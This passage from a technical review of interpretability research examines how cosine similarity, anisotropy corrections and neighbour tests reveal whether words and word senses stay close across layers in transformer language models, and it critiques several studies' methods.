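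Leaving out the first token is not always enough. Shin and colleagues note that in some models the sink also forms at delimiters such as full stops and line breaks. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes further sinks, found in certain models, that differ from the one at the start of the text. It is safer to check the length of every vector in every layer and leave out the extreme ones.

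### What each correction does to the vectors

A made-up layer shows how the corrections differ. It has 768 coordinates, 767 of which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across tokens. The last is a rogue dimension, with a value of 60 for half of the tokens and 10 for the other half. In this example, one pair of unrelated tokens both have the value 60, and one pair of related tokens have the values 60 and 10. Over the 767 ordinary coordinates, the unrelated pair has a cosine of 0 and the related pair has a cosine of 0.5.

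| Measure | Unrelated pair, same rogue value | Related pair, different rogue values |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| After mean-centring | 0.45 | −0.17 |
| After standardisation | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| After removing the top component | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Rank correlation | 0.00 | 0.49 |

**Mean-centring** subtracts the layer's average vector μ from every hidden state:

x′ = x − μ

Centring removes anything that all tokens share but doesn't change the spread of a rogue dimension. In the table, the related pair still looks less similar than the unrelated pair after centring. Timkey and van Schijndel found the same problem in real models. Centring alone brought considerable gains in most of them, but it failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates with exceptionally high variance still determined which pairs were similar.

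The mean has to come from a broad sample of tokens, because centring a small set of related words on its own mean removes the similarity being measured. For example, centring "Paris" and "London" on their own average makes them point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. For n vectors that have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, the average pairwise cosine is always −1/(n − 1), however similar they were before.

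Subtracting a single mean may not be enough, even if it comes from a broad sample. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, found that GPT-2's hidden states form two separate clusters. Suppose that the clusters are equally large and that, after the overall mean is subtracted, their centres lie 3 units from the origin on opposite sides. If each token also has its own component of length 1, at a right angle to the line between the centres and to every other token's component, pairs within a cluster have a cosine of 0.9 and pairs across clusters −0.9. The overall average is close to 0, so centring appears to have worked. Subtracting each cluster's own mean instead brings the cosine of each pair to about 0. When Cai and colleagues did this for GPT-2, the average cosine fell close to 0 throughout the layers.

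But centring each cluster also erases the distance between clusters. This loses little if one cluster contains mostly first tokens, but it removes a grouping that matters if the clusters separate function words from nouns. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021) found in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* that centring also doesn't make the vectors point evenly in all directions. In their plot of GPT-2, the centred vectors lie along a line, so their cosines are strongly positive or strongly negative and cancel out when averaged.

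**Standardisation** also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σ_i:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / σ_i

Every coordinate then varies by the same amount, so none can dominate. Of the corrections that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, standardisation brought cosines closest to human similarity judgements overall, although it did not help in BERT's early layers. But a coordinate with tiny, meaningless fluctuations now counts as much as one with real information. Standardisation also works on one coordinate at a time, so it will not remove a dominant direction that runs diagonally across hundreds of coordinates, each of which can look normal on its own.

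**Removing top components** deals with that case. After centring, principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions p_1, p_2 and so on along which the vectors vary most, and the correction deletes the first D of them:

x′ = (x − μ) − Σ ((x − μ) · p_j) p_j, for j = 1 to D

The usual rule sets D, the number of components removed, to about a hundredth of the number of coordinates, or 7 for a space of 768. Timkey and van Schijndel found that the result depends heavily on D. In RoBERTa, removing one component gave better agreement with human judgements than removing seven, and in GPT-2's final layer no value of D helped much.

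The deleted directions can contain grammar. Rajaee and Pilehvar removed the top components of each cluster separately and checked what happened to the nearest neighbours of "the", "of", full stops and commas. They used 200 groups of six sentences, where the sentences in each group share a structure but not a meaning. After the removal, fewer nearest neighbours came from the same structural group. The correction helps with tasks about meaning partly because it weakens this structural information, so it is risky for anyone studying function words.

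The removal can also reverse which of two distances is larger. Beforehand, an occurrence of a verb in BERT was on average 14.2 away from occurrences with the same tense but a different meaning, and 14.9 away from those with the same meaning but a different tense. Afterwards, the distances were 10.5 and 10.3. The order also flipped in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. So whether tense or meaning matters more for closeness depends on the correction. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) raises the possibility that anisotropy comes partly from the way transformers encode syntax. If so, no correction can remove all of the anisotropy without affecting the grammatical information.

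**Rank correlation** needs no average over a corpus. It replaces each of a vector's n coordinates with its rank within that vector, from smallest to largest, and correlates the ranks of the two vectors. Without ties, this is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between the two ranks of coordinate i. A value of 60 and a value of 10 both simply become the top rank, so the rogue dimension hardly matters. Rank correlation improved on raw cosine in every layer of every model that Timkey and van Schijndel tested, though often by less than standardisation. But it discards the size of all coordinates, including differences that the model may use. It also leaves in place any shared pattern that runs through many ordinary coordinates, so it still needs a random-pair baseline.

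### Comparing neighbours and whole layers

Another approach is to ask how much the arrangement of tokens changes from one layer to the next. Neighbour overlap does this for a single token. Find its k nearest neighbours in two layers, and count how many are on both lists:

overlap = number of shared neighbours / k

With 1,000 other tokens and k = 10, two unrelated lists would share 1% of their entries on average. A uniform rise in all cosines doesn't affect the overlap, since the order of the neighbours stays the same. But the overlap can be low even if the tokens have barely moved, because a tiny change can reorder many tokens that are at nearly the same distance.

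Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares all pairs at once. It computes the similarity of every pair among the same items in both layers and correlates the two lists:

RSA = correlation of s_l(i, j) with s_m(i, j), over all pairs i < j

Here s_l(i, j) and s_m(i, j) are the similarities of tokens i and j in layers l and m. Timkey and van Schijndel report r², the square of such a correlation, between the similarities in a single layer before and after a deletion.

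RSA does not detect convergence. If every cosine s becomes (s + 9)/10, as in the shared-vector example, all the cosines end up between 0.8 and 1, but RSA is still exactly 1. RSA also gives little weight to related words, because few pairs are related. Among 100 words there are 4,950 pairs. Suppose 20 of those pairs are related and their cosines drop from 0.6 to about 0, while the unrelated pairs keep their values, which average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. RSA would still be about 0.93.

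Neither measure removes the effect of rogue dimensions. The same coordinate tends to stay extreme from layer to layer because the residual stream preserves it. Two layers can therefore have similar neighbours and a high RSA mainly because of that coordinate, so it is better to correct the vectors before applying either measure.

Similarity scores between layers also need a baseline. Mittal and colleagues used linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), a relative of RSA, on 2,048 tokens, and report a floor of about 0.20 for random pairs. This floor is expected, because linear CKA between two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d coordinates each is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.20 for their 2,048 tokens and 512 coordinates. Their value of about 0.43 between the embeddings and most later states is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks.

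### Does average cosine measure isotropy at all?

Rudman and colleagues object that average cosine doesn't measure isotropy. A cloud of vectors is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, wherever its centre lies, but average cosine depends mainly on where the centre is. A perfectly round cloud far from the origin has an average cosine near 1, and a long thin cloud centred on the origin has one near 0. Average cosine has only one of the six properties they require of a measure of isotropy, which is that rotating the cloud doesn't change it.

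Their alternative, IsoScore, first rotates the vectors onto their principal components and takes the variance v_i along each one. Their formula has several steps, but it simplifies to

k = (Σ v_i)² / Σ v_i² and IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of coordinates and k estimates how many of them the cloud uses evenly. If all variances are equal, k is n and the score is 1. If all the variance lies along one line, k is 1 and the score is 0.

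IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT), and it did not fall noticeably from early to late layers. So the claim that later layers use fewer dimensions, which is based on rising average cosines, does not hold for these models. The objection is convincing about the shape of the cloud, but the random-pair baseline is still needed, because anyone who compares tokens by cosine has to know what cosine unrelated tokens have, whatever causes it.

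IsoScore can't fill that role because it describes a whole layer rather than a pair of tokens. A single rogue dimension can also determine its value. In the made-up layer above, the score is 0.005, which implies that the tokens use about 5 of the 768 dimensions, even though they vary evenly along all 767 non-rogue dimensions.

A high IsoScore is also not a good goal for a correction. Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that a cloud of points cannot both be isotropic and contain well-defined clusters. When they trained existing sentence and word vectors on four classification tasks, IsoScore fell as the clusters became clearer, with correlations between −0.81 and −0.98.

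Their claim is too strong as a general rule. Four tight clusters at the corners of a square are separate, yet they vary equally in both directions and have an IsoScore of 1. The conflict does arise when there are fewer clusters than dimensions, as is normally the case in a language model. The centres of 50 clusters span at most 49 directions, so a correction that made the variance equal in all 768 dimensions would have to magnify the differences inside each cluster until the clusters overlapped.

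## Does a word stay close to itself in different sentences?

Two occurrences of the same token are the easiest case because they start from the same embedding, so any difference between them comes from the layers or from position vectors, if the model adds them.

### How self-similarity changes with depth

Ethayarajh used two measures that work best as a pair. A word's self-similarity in a layer is the average cosine similarity between its hidden states in different contexts:

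SelfSim(w) = average of cos(h_j, h_k) over all pairs of different occurrences j and k of w

Intra-sentence similarity compares each of the n words in a sentence with the sentence's average vector s:

IntraSim = (1/n) Σ cos(s, h_i), where s = (1/n) Σ h_i

If self-similarity falls while intra-sentence similarity rises, context moves the words of a sentence towards a common point. If both are low, context changes each word differently.

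The sentences came from the SemEval Semantic Textual Similarity tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words recur in different sentences. "Dog", for example, appears in one sentence about a dog running on a road and in another about a dog with bacon on its back. Ethayarajh kept only words that appeared in at least five different contexts and subtracted each layer's random-pair baseline from the results.

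In ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, average self-similarity fell with depth. GPT-2 had the lowest values, and its last-layer self-similarity was almost zero after the subtraction. Words like "the" and "of" have few senses but were among the least self-similar in all layers, so the variety of a word's contexts seems to matter more than its number of meanings.

In ELMo, words in the same sentence became more similar to each other in higher layers. In BERT, they mostly became less similar, but stayed more similar than random pairs of words. In GPT-2, they were no more similar than random pairs in most layers.

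Some of this comes from the measures. GPT-2's baseline in the last layer is so high that similarity can barely exceed it. Intra-sentence similarity is also inflated because each word is part of the average it is compared with. Ten vectors of equal length at right angles to each other each have a cosine of 0.32 with their mean, although every pair has a cosine of 0. Subtracting a baseline for pairs doesn't correct this. The effect may explain part of the result for ELMo and BERT, which stayed above 0.20 in all but one layer. In GPT-2, the very long vector at the first position probably dominates the sentence average. If so, the measure mostly reflects how close the other words are to the first one.

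Ethayarajh also concluded that a single fixed vector could explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's hidden states, on average, in any layer of any model. The measure was the share of variance along the first principal component:

MEV = σ_1² / Σ σ_i²

Here the σ_i are the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the word's hidden states. The reported figures don't fit this formula. For vectors of equal length, MEV can't be lower than their average cosine similarity, and it should be 1 in ELMo's input layer, where every occurrence of a word has the same vector. Yet the raw averages for ELMo and BERT are below 5% in all layers. The software probably subtracted the word's average vector first, as PCA normally does. If so, the 5% describes only what remains after removing the best fixed vector, and is weak evidence of how well that vector would represent the word.

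### What remains without the rogue dimensions

In an appendix, Timkey and van Schijndel repeated both measurements in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, before and after deleting the five coordinates that contribute most to the average cosine. With all coordinates included, occurrences of the same word in GPT-2 and XLNet could be no more similar than random tokens. With those five deleted, self-similarity was consistently high in every layer of all four models, and the random-pair baseline never exceeded 0.25.

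Two of the 2019 findings still hold after the deletion. Context changes a word's vector, and a word is still more similar to itself than to random words. But the claim that GPT-2's last layer has lost nearly all trace of the word no longer holds. The models' differences in intra-sentence similarity also mostly disappear, because the similarity now rises steadily with depth, as we would expect from attention's averaging. The problem with the sentence average remains, so the rise is better evidence than the exact values.

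Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked at how much of the change comes from nearby words. They ran each passage from a sample of the Pile, a large text collection, through a model twice, once in full and once cut down to the last few tokens. They took the mean-centred cosine similarity between the two hidden states at the final token. When the shortened passage had five tokens, the similarity was high in the early layers but below 1. It fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly levelled off, apart from a rise in the last layer.

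Keeping only the current token gave a much lower similarity than keeping five tokens, even after the first layer. So adjacent words change a token's vector almost immediately, while much of the effect of more distant text comes over the next several layers. Distant text affected punctuation especially early. Tokens made of letters, except very common words, hardly changed in the first layer if the model had ten tokens of text.

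### The same word among 10,000 hidden states

A direct way to test whether a word stays close to itself is to check which hidden states are nearest to its own. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, did this for nouns in Qwen3-8B, an open decoder model with 36 layers. Each sample was three full Wikipedia sentences and the start of a fourth, ending at the target noun. They took the hidden state at that last token from every layer.

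Every condition had 10,000 samples, but the number of different nouns ranged from 1 to 10,000. With 100 nouns, for instance, each noun had 100 samples, and the score was the fraction of a sample's 99 nearest neighbours that were the same noun. In general, with m samples per noun, the number of neighbours k was m − 1, so a score of 1 means that all the other occurrences of a noun are closer to the sample than any occurrence of a different noun.

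In the early and middle layers, the score was close to 1 in every condition they could test. It declined in the later layers, most in the conditions with many nouns, where it ended at around 0.2 to 0.4. That is still far above chance. With 5,000 nouns and two samples of each, the score is the share of samples whose nearest neighbour is the other sample of the same noun, and a random guess would be right 1 time in 9,999.

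The steeper decline with many nouns is to be expected, because a set of 5,000 probably contains many with similar meanings and uses, while a set of 25 may not contain any that could be mistaken for each other. The decline in late layers may also be related to the model preparing to predict the next word.

Osman and colleagues report these scores only for Qwen3-8B. For seven other models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters), they provide indirect evidence from intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which neighbouring points vary. In all seven, the estimated dimension changed once the neighbourhood was too large to contain only occurrences of one word. This is expected if each word forms its own cluster in these models too, but it doesn't show how pure the clusters are.

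### Why low self-similarity can leave the neighbours unchanged

A word's self-similarity can fall a long way while its nearest neighbours stay the same, because the neighbours depend only on which vectors are closest, not on how close they are. Suppose that after mean-centring, each hidden state is the sum of a context part and a word part that is the same for every occurrence of the word. Let each word part have length 1, and let all word parts and context parts be at right angles to each other.

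| Length of the context part | Cosine, same word | Cosine, different words | Distance, same word | Distance, different words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.58 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0 | 4.24 | 4.47 |

Self-similarity drops from 0.80 to 0.10, and two occurrences of the word end up six times farther apart. But other words are even farther away, so in both cases an occurrence's nearest neighbours are all occurrences of the same word.

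But the margin is now small. Suppose two different words appear in similar contexts, so that their context parts have a cosine of 0.2 instead of 0. With context parts of length 3, their hidden states have a cosine of 0.18, more than the 0.10 between two occurrences of the same word in unrelated contexts. Other words then start to appear among the neighbours, and do so more often in a large set, where more of the contexts are alike.

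This also explains how the older and newer results fit together. An average cosine shows how much of the vector comes from the word, while the neighbour test shows whether that part is still enough to tell the word from others. (The models differ too, so the comparison between GPT-2's self-similarity and Qwen's neighbours is only a loose one.)

### Do the uses of "bank" separate by sense?

If all occurrences of a word form a cluster, that cluster may contain smaller groups. In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a chosen word and plotted the word's hidden states in BERT. The hidden states for "die" fell into three clear groups with different meanings, and one group was ordered by how many people died.

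They then measured how well BERT's hidden states separate word senses. Using SemCor, a collection of texts with the sense of each word marked by hand, they averaged the hidden states for each sense and assigned each new occurrence to the sense with the closest average. This method beat the best earlier system, with an F1 score of 71.1 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall. Accuracy rose through the layers up to the last.

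However, always choosing a word's most frequent sense scored 64.8, so the hidden states added about six points. The test set contains many senses that are hard to tell apart, so it is a stricter test than separating river banks from financial ones. *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* describes a similar 2019 test by Wiedemann and colleagues. They assigned each occurrence the most common sense among its nearest neighbours and got results competitive with the best systems of the time.

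*BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021) also cites later work in which the senses of a word often formed connected regions. But *To Word Senses and Beyond* (2024) cites a review by Haber and Poesio, which found that the hidden states of different senses may overlap, even though models can detect when a word has several senses.

Coenen and colleagues suggested that information about word sense lies in a small part of the space. They trained a linear map to bring uses with the same sense together, and its score hardly changed when it reduced the 768 coordinates to 128 (71.2). A random map to 128 coordinates scored 69.6, so this is only weak evidence for a special subspace. The trained map's much larger gains in earlier layers are more useful, because they show that those layers contain information about senses that plain cosine similarity partly misses.

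Another of their experiments shows that context can push a word towards the wrong sense. They took 25,096 pairs of sentences that used the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". In the last layer, the share of words closer to the average of the wrong sense than to that of the right one rose from 2.43% to 8.23%. Joining a random sentence instead had no such effect.

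Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) report the most detailed results for decoders in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*. They measured the cosine distance between two uses of the same word that have unrelated meanings, for about 160 pairs per model. As a control, they compared words in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

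| Cosine distance between two uses | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, different senses (mean) | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, different senses (median) | 0.483 | 0.546 | 0.482 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, different senses (median) | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, reordered sentences (median) | 0.113 | 0.223 | 0.190 |

Scott and colleagues conclude that a word's senses are farthest apart in the middle layers and move partly back together later, even though the model's predictions after the two uses differ most at the end. Words with related senses, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device, followed the same pattern.

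I don't think these distances show a separation by sense. All three models are decoders, so a token's hidden state doesn't depend on the words after it. One of the pairs for "bank" is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". In both sentences, the words that indicate the sense come after "bank", so the distance reflects only the different openings. The published list also includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", for which the hidden states at "pen" must be identical.

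Distances in the control also peak in the middle layers, which raises a further doubt. The gap between the two Llama rows shrinks from 0.37 to 0.32 to 0.29. The control's reordered sentences also share all their words, while the sentences with different senses share few, so a better control would use the same sense of a word in two unrelated sentences.

The distances also aren't compared with a random-pair baseline. Timkey and van Schijndel's baselines for GPT-2 imply that random tokens are about 0.41 apart in the early layers, 0.52 in the middle and 0.33 in the late ones. Divided by these baselines, the distances between the two uses are 0.17, 0.41 and 0.51, so the uses keep moving apart instead of coming back together in the late layers. This is a rough calculation, since the baselines come from other texts and the result depends heavily on the final layer.

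Scott and colleagues also took two sentences containing the same word and swapped the word's hidden states. When they did this in the late layers, around 95% of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those of the other sentence. The late states therefore still differ in ways that affect prediction. But near the end of a decoder, the prediction at a position depends almost entirely on the hidden state there, so a swap would carry over any difference between the contexts, even one unrelated to the word's sense.

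A 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, which Scott and colleagues summarise, gives better support for a late decline in some decoders. After correcting for anisotropy, the study found that separation between senses in the Llama and Qwen families rose and then fell partway back in the late layers. The best layer differed between model families, so there seems to be no single depth at which the uses of "bank" are farthest apart.

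## Do different words with related meanings stay close?

"Cat" and "dog" can end up closer together than they started, unlike two occurrences of "bank". To judge whether a layer places related words well, researchers need a standard from outside the model. The oldest is people's ratings of how similar two words are.

### Why late layers seemed to lose word meaning

*Interpreting Pretrained Contextualized Representations via Reductions to Static Embeddings* (Bommasani, Davis and Cardie, 2020) uses four sets of human ratings of word pairs. RG65 has 65 pairs of nouns, WS353 has 353 pairs that can be related in any way, SimLex-999 focuses on similarity in a stricter sense, and SimVerb-3500 covers verbs. Together they contain 4,917 pairs drawn from 2,005 words.

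People rate pairs of words outside any sentence, but a word's hidden state depends on the text around it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore averaged each word's hidden states over many Wikipedia sentences to get one vector per word in each layer. They ranked the pairs by the cosine similarity of their vectors and used rank correlation to compare this ranking with the human one.

With about 50 sentences per word, BERT-base scored best in layers 0 to 3, and its scores dropped sharply after that. In RoBERTa-base, none of the 12 layers improved on layer 0 for any of the four datasets. Taken at face value, these results mean that related words start out well arranged and the layers make the arrangement worse.

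But the best layer changed when the averages included more sentences. The table gives the highest correlation with SimLex-999 for three 24-layer models and the layer where each occurred.

| Model | About 50 sentences per word | About 250 | About 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.50 (layer 1) | 0.51 (layer 6) | 0.52 (layer 15) |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.50 (layer 0) | 0.52 (layer 18) | 0.53 (layer 18) |
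| XLNet | 0.55 (layer 6) | 0.58 (layer 8) | 0.59 (layer 9) |

The correlations barely change, so several layers must be nearly as good as the best one. Still, we would expect the shift towards later layers if context has a larger effect there. Suppose again that a hidden state is the sum of a word part of length 1 and a context part of length 3. If the word parts of "cat" and "dog" have a cosine of 0.5 and all other pairs of parts are at right angles, single occurrences of the two words have a cosine of 0.05. Averaging 100 occurrences of each word shrinks the context part to a length of 0.3, and the cosine between the averages rises to 0.46.

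This also limits what we can learn from the ratings. In a given layer, the average vectors for "cat" and "dog" can be close even when the vectors for individual occurrences of the two words are almost at right angles.

In the final layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, the correlation with human ratings had almost disappeared. Timkey and van Schijndel suspected that rogue dimensions were hiding it. They repeated the test on these four models with 200 to 500 sentences per word and 4,577 of the pairs, first with raw cosines and then with corrected ones. After standardisation, cosines from the late layers correlated with human ratings at least as strongly as those from the middle layers, on average over the four datasets.

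The correction only rescales the same vectors, so the late layers must already have contained the information. Raw cosines did not show it because rogue dimensions changed how the pairs ranked by similarity.

So the claim that late layers lose word meaning doesn't survive the correction, at least for averaged vectors in these four models.

### Similar things and things that go together

Related words can be of the same type, like "cat" and "rat", or go together, like "cat" and "meow". *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) compares models with people on 2,539 word triplets. People chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The model's choice was the word with the higher cosine similarity to the third inside the model. The score is the share of triplets on which the model's choice matches that of the majority of people, so guessing would give 0.5.

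They tested 32 models from six families. Each word went in by itself, without a sentence, and they took the mean-centred hidden state at its last token. In their best layers, many models reached about 0.8. An individual person agrees with the majority 82% of the time, so this is close to human level. The small OpenELM-450M reached 0.82 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.81, which suggests that size matters little. (The best-layer scores are slightly flattering because the same triplets served to pick the layer and to score it.)

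Scores generally rose until the later layers, but the pattern varied by model. In OpenELM-1.1B, they rose almost steadily until the last third of the layers, while Gemma-2-2B had two peaks. The models processed each word on its own, so context from other words can't explain these changes.

Instruction tuning, the extra training that makes a model follow requests, seemed to help some model families a great deal. Qwen-2.5-7B went from 0.66 to 0.79 and Minitron-4B from 0.59 to 0.78, while Llama-3.1-8B gained only 0.01. But the tuned models received each word inside a chat template, while the untuned ones received only the word, plus a start marker if the model required one. Qwen-2.5 doesn't add a start marker by default, so a one-token word would be the first token of the text, and its vector could be one of the extremely long ones. Part of the apparent gain from tuning may come from the template.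 Running the untuned models with some fixed text in front of each word would test this.

The models' rankings sometimes differed from people's choices. Given "cat", most people chose "meow" over "rat", but "rat" was closer in every untuned model. People also chose "lint" over "dishwasher" for "dryer" and "pier" over "toothbrush" for "surfboard", while the models had the reverse order. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that people sometimes match words by association where models match them by type, but they warn that a few examples can't establish this.

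If the suggestion is right, a layer can agree poorly with human ratings and still retain a word's meaning. The layer may place "cat" among animals, while the people rating the word were thinking of sounds. The choice of dataset also matters, because SimLex-999's ratings reflect similarity of type more than WS353's do.

A model can place words well in its hidden states without being able to use that placement in its answers. The tuned Qwen-2.5-0.5B scored 0.80 on hidden states, but when the researchers asked it the same questions in words, it agreed with people only 44% of the time. The larger models did about as well in words as on hidden states.

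### Comparing a model's choices with its own hidden states

Which words count as related may differ from model to model, so Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, compared each model with itself. They used eight instruction-tuned decoders with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b, Qwen2.5-7B and phi-4, and a vocabulary of 5,000 frequent English nouns.

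The models did two tasks. In forced choice, a model saw a noun with 16 candidates and picked the two most closely related to it. Over 313 rounds, every other noun in the vocabulary appeared once as a candidate. In free association, the model produced five words in response to each noun, repeating this 126 times with different random seeds. The two tasks totaled more than 17.5 million trials.

The answers give each noun a row of counts, one for each word the model could choose or produce. Schiekiera and colleagues reweighted the counts to reduce the influence of words that come up for almost every noun, then measured how similar two nouns are by the cosine between their rows. "Dog" and "cat" therefore count as similar if the model picks the same words for both, even if it never picks "cat" for "dog". Forced choice doesn't separate similarity of type from association, because the model is told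 to pick words that are "most similar or closely related", with "cat" and "leash" given as a good answer for "dog".

They tried four inputs for the hidden states. One was a set of 50 web sentences, over which they averaged the noun's vectors. The other three were fixed prompts, namely the question "What is the meaning of the word …?" and the instructions for each of the two tasks. If the tokeniser split a noun into pieces, they averaged the pieces. In each layer, they subtracted the average vector of all the nouns before computing cosines.

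They used representational similarity analysis on 500,000 random pairs of nouns, correlating the hidden-state cosines with several other measures of similarity. The table shows the correlations averaged over all eight models and all layers except the embeddings. FastText is an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In the last column, the hidden-state cosines are correlated with each pair's average cosine over all layers of the other seven models.

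| Input for the hidden states | Forced choice | Free association | FastText | Other seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Question about meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.21 | about 0.8 |
| Forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 | about 0.8 |
| Free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.21 | about 0.8 |

Nouns that a model treats alike in forced choice tend to have similar hidden states, although the match is far from complete. The match is much weaker for free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the weaker match to the data rather than the models, because open-ended answers are spread over thousands of words, so two nouns rarely share many of them.

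Hidden states from the free-association instructions match the forced choices just as well as those from the forced-choice instructions do, and those from the question about meaning come close. So the match doesn't come only from reusing the instructions that produced the choices. In all three prompts, every noun follows exactly the same words, so subtracting the average vector removes most of what the prompt contributed. With natural sentences, each noun has its own 50 contexts, and part of their influence stays in that noun's average.

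The input also changed which layers agreed best with forced choice. Agreement peaked about 30% of the way through the model with the fixed prompts and about 72% of the way through with averaged sentences. In early and middle layers, the correlation was 0.47 for the fixed prompts and 0.31 for the averaged sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues also report that the averaged sentences peak at layer 42 when all models are combined. That number is misleading because only Gemma-2-9b has 42 layers, so the end of the combined curve describes that model alone.

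The study's averages ranged from 0.08, for Qwen2.5-7B with averaged sentences, to 0.55, for Gemma-2-9b with the forced-choice instructions. Very long first-token vectors may explain Qwen's result too. If a noun opens one of its 50 sentences and has a vector of length 100 there, while the other 49 vectors have length 1, that one sentence contributes a length of 2 to the average and the rest together contribute less than 1. The average would then depend mostly on the noun's position in one sentence. This is a guess, but anyone who averages hidden states can check it by comparing the vectors' lengths.

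These correlations give little weight to related pairs, so comparing nearest neighbours tests more directly whether related words are close. On average, one of a noun's five nearest neighbours by hidden state was also among its five nearest by forced choice (an overlap of 0.20). With 200 neighbours, the overlap was 0.29. The overlap expected by chance is 0.001 for five neighbours and 0.04 for 200, so the two lists share far more neighbours than random lists would, but most of their neighbours still differ.

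The input made less difference to neighbour overlap. The best overlap with forced choice was about 0.30 for the two sets of task instructions and 0.26 for the question about meaning, with averaged sentences in between. Averaging natural sentences weakened the overall match between the two arrangements, but it did not give worse neighbours than the question about meaning.

The last column of the table is the most useful for judging whether words *stay* close. With fixed prompts, the layers of a model have an average correlation of about 0.8 with one common set of noun similarities, taken from seven other models. The layers could not all match it this well if they rearranged the nouns completely. However, two layers that each correlate at 0.8 with this set could still correlate at only 0.28 with each other, although a much higher value is likely. Correlating the layers of one model directly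 would settle this.

Some of the arrangement the models share may also have little to do with meaning. For example, all eight models could separate frequent nouns from rarer ones, or single-token nouns from nouns split into several tokens. Mean-centring removes neither effect. FastText, which has no layers and doesn't use a model's tokens, correlates with the hidden states at only about 0.2.

### Why studies disagree about the best layer

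These experiments put the best layer for word meaning almost everywhere between the embeddings and the end of the model.

| Study | Input for each word | Correction | Compared with | Where agreement is highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues, BERT-base | about 50 sentences, averaged | none | human ratings | first quarter |
| Timkey and van Schijndel | 200–500 sentences, averaged | standardisation | human ratings | late layers match or beat the middle ones |
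| Linhardt and colleagues | the word alone | mean-centring | human choices | usually later layers, depending on the model |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | a fixed prompt | mean-centring | the model's own choices | about 30% of depth |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | 50 sentences, averaged | mean-centring | the model's own choices | about 72% of depth |

The two rows for Schiekiera and colleagues differ only in the input, so the input alone can move the peak by 40% of a model's depth. Correcting the vectors also matters, because the late layers recovered when Timkey and van Schijndel changed only that. BERT-base did best in its first quarter and the newer models did best at 72% of depth, even though both studies averaged about 50 sentences. Centring the vectors probably explains much of this gap, but the models and the standard of comparison also differed, so they may explain some of it.

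It is harder to explain why isolated words match human choices best in later layers, while nouns in a fixed prompt match the model's own choices best at 30% depth. Context doesn't vary between words in either case. The difference may come from the measures, because each triplet depends on a single comparison between two candidates, while representational similarity analysis covers mostly unrelated pairs. It may also come from the fixed prompt, because much the same next word fits after every noun, which could make late hidden states more alike. Running the triplets and the correlations on the same hidden states could separate these explanations.

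Studies also disagree about testing words in isolation. Bommasani and colleagues found that isolated words gave substantially worse results than averaging a word's vectors across sentences, and argued that a model has probably never seen a word on its own. Linhardt and colleagues got near-human scores from isolated words, but they used newer models and centred vectors, and their task of choosing between two words is easier than ranking thousands of pairs.

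The studies support the claim that related nouns remain closer than unrelated ones through most of a model, after correction and when researchers average over contexts or keep the context fixed. None of these measures shows whether related words move closer together from layer to layer, because a change that affects all pairs alike leaves the rankings and correlations unchanged.

### Names made of several tokens

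The evidence so far is about ordinary words. Names such as "New York" raise an extra problem because they often consist of several tokens, so the model has no single embedding for the whole name.

A decoder has to assemble the name at its last token. At " York", attention can bring in information from " New". The layer adds this to the vector at " York", and the MLP can then respond to the combination differently than it would to either token alone. Later layers can add what the model has learned about the city. Assembly can start in the first layer, since the Google DeepMind experiment with shortened passages found that adjacent words change a token's vector even there. That experiment doesn't show how many layers a name takes to assemble, which may differ between a famous city and an obscure person.

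The position at " New" never receives this information, because each position in a decoder can attend only to itself and earlier positions. After the same opening words, the hidden state at " New" is identical in every layer whether the next token is " York" or " Zealand". If names are compared at their first token, New York and New Zealand will therefore appear to be the same.

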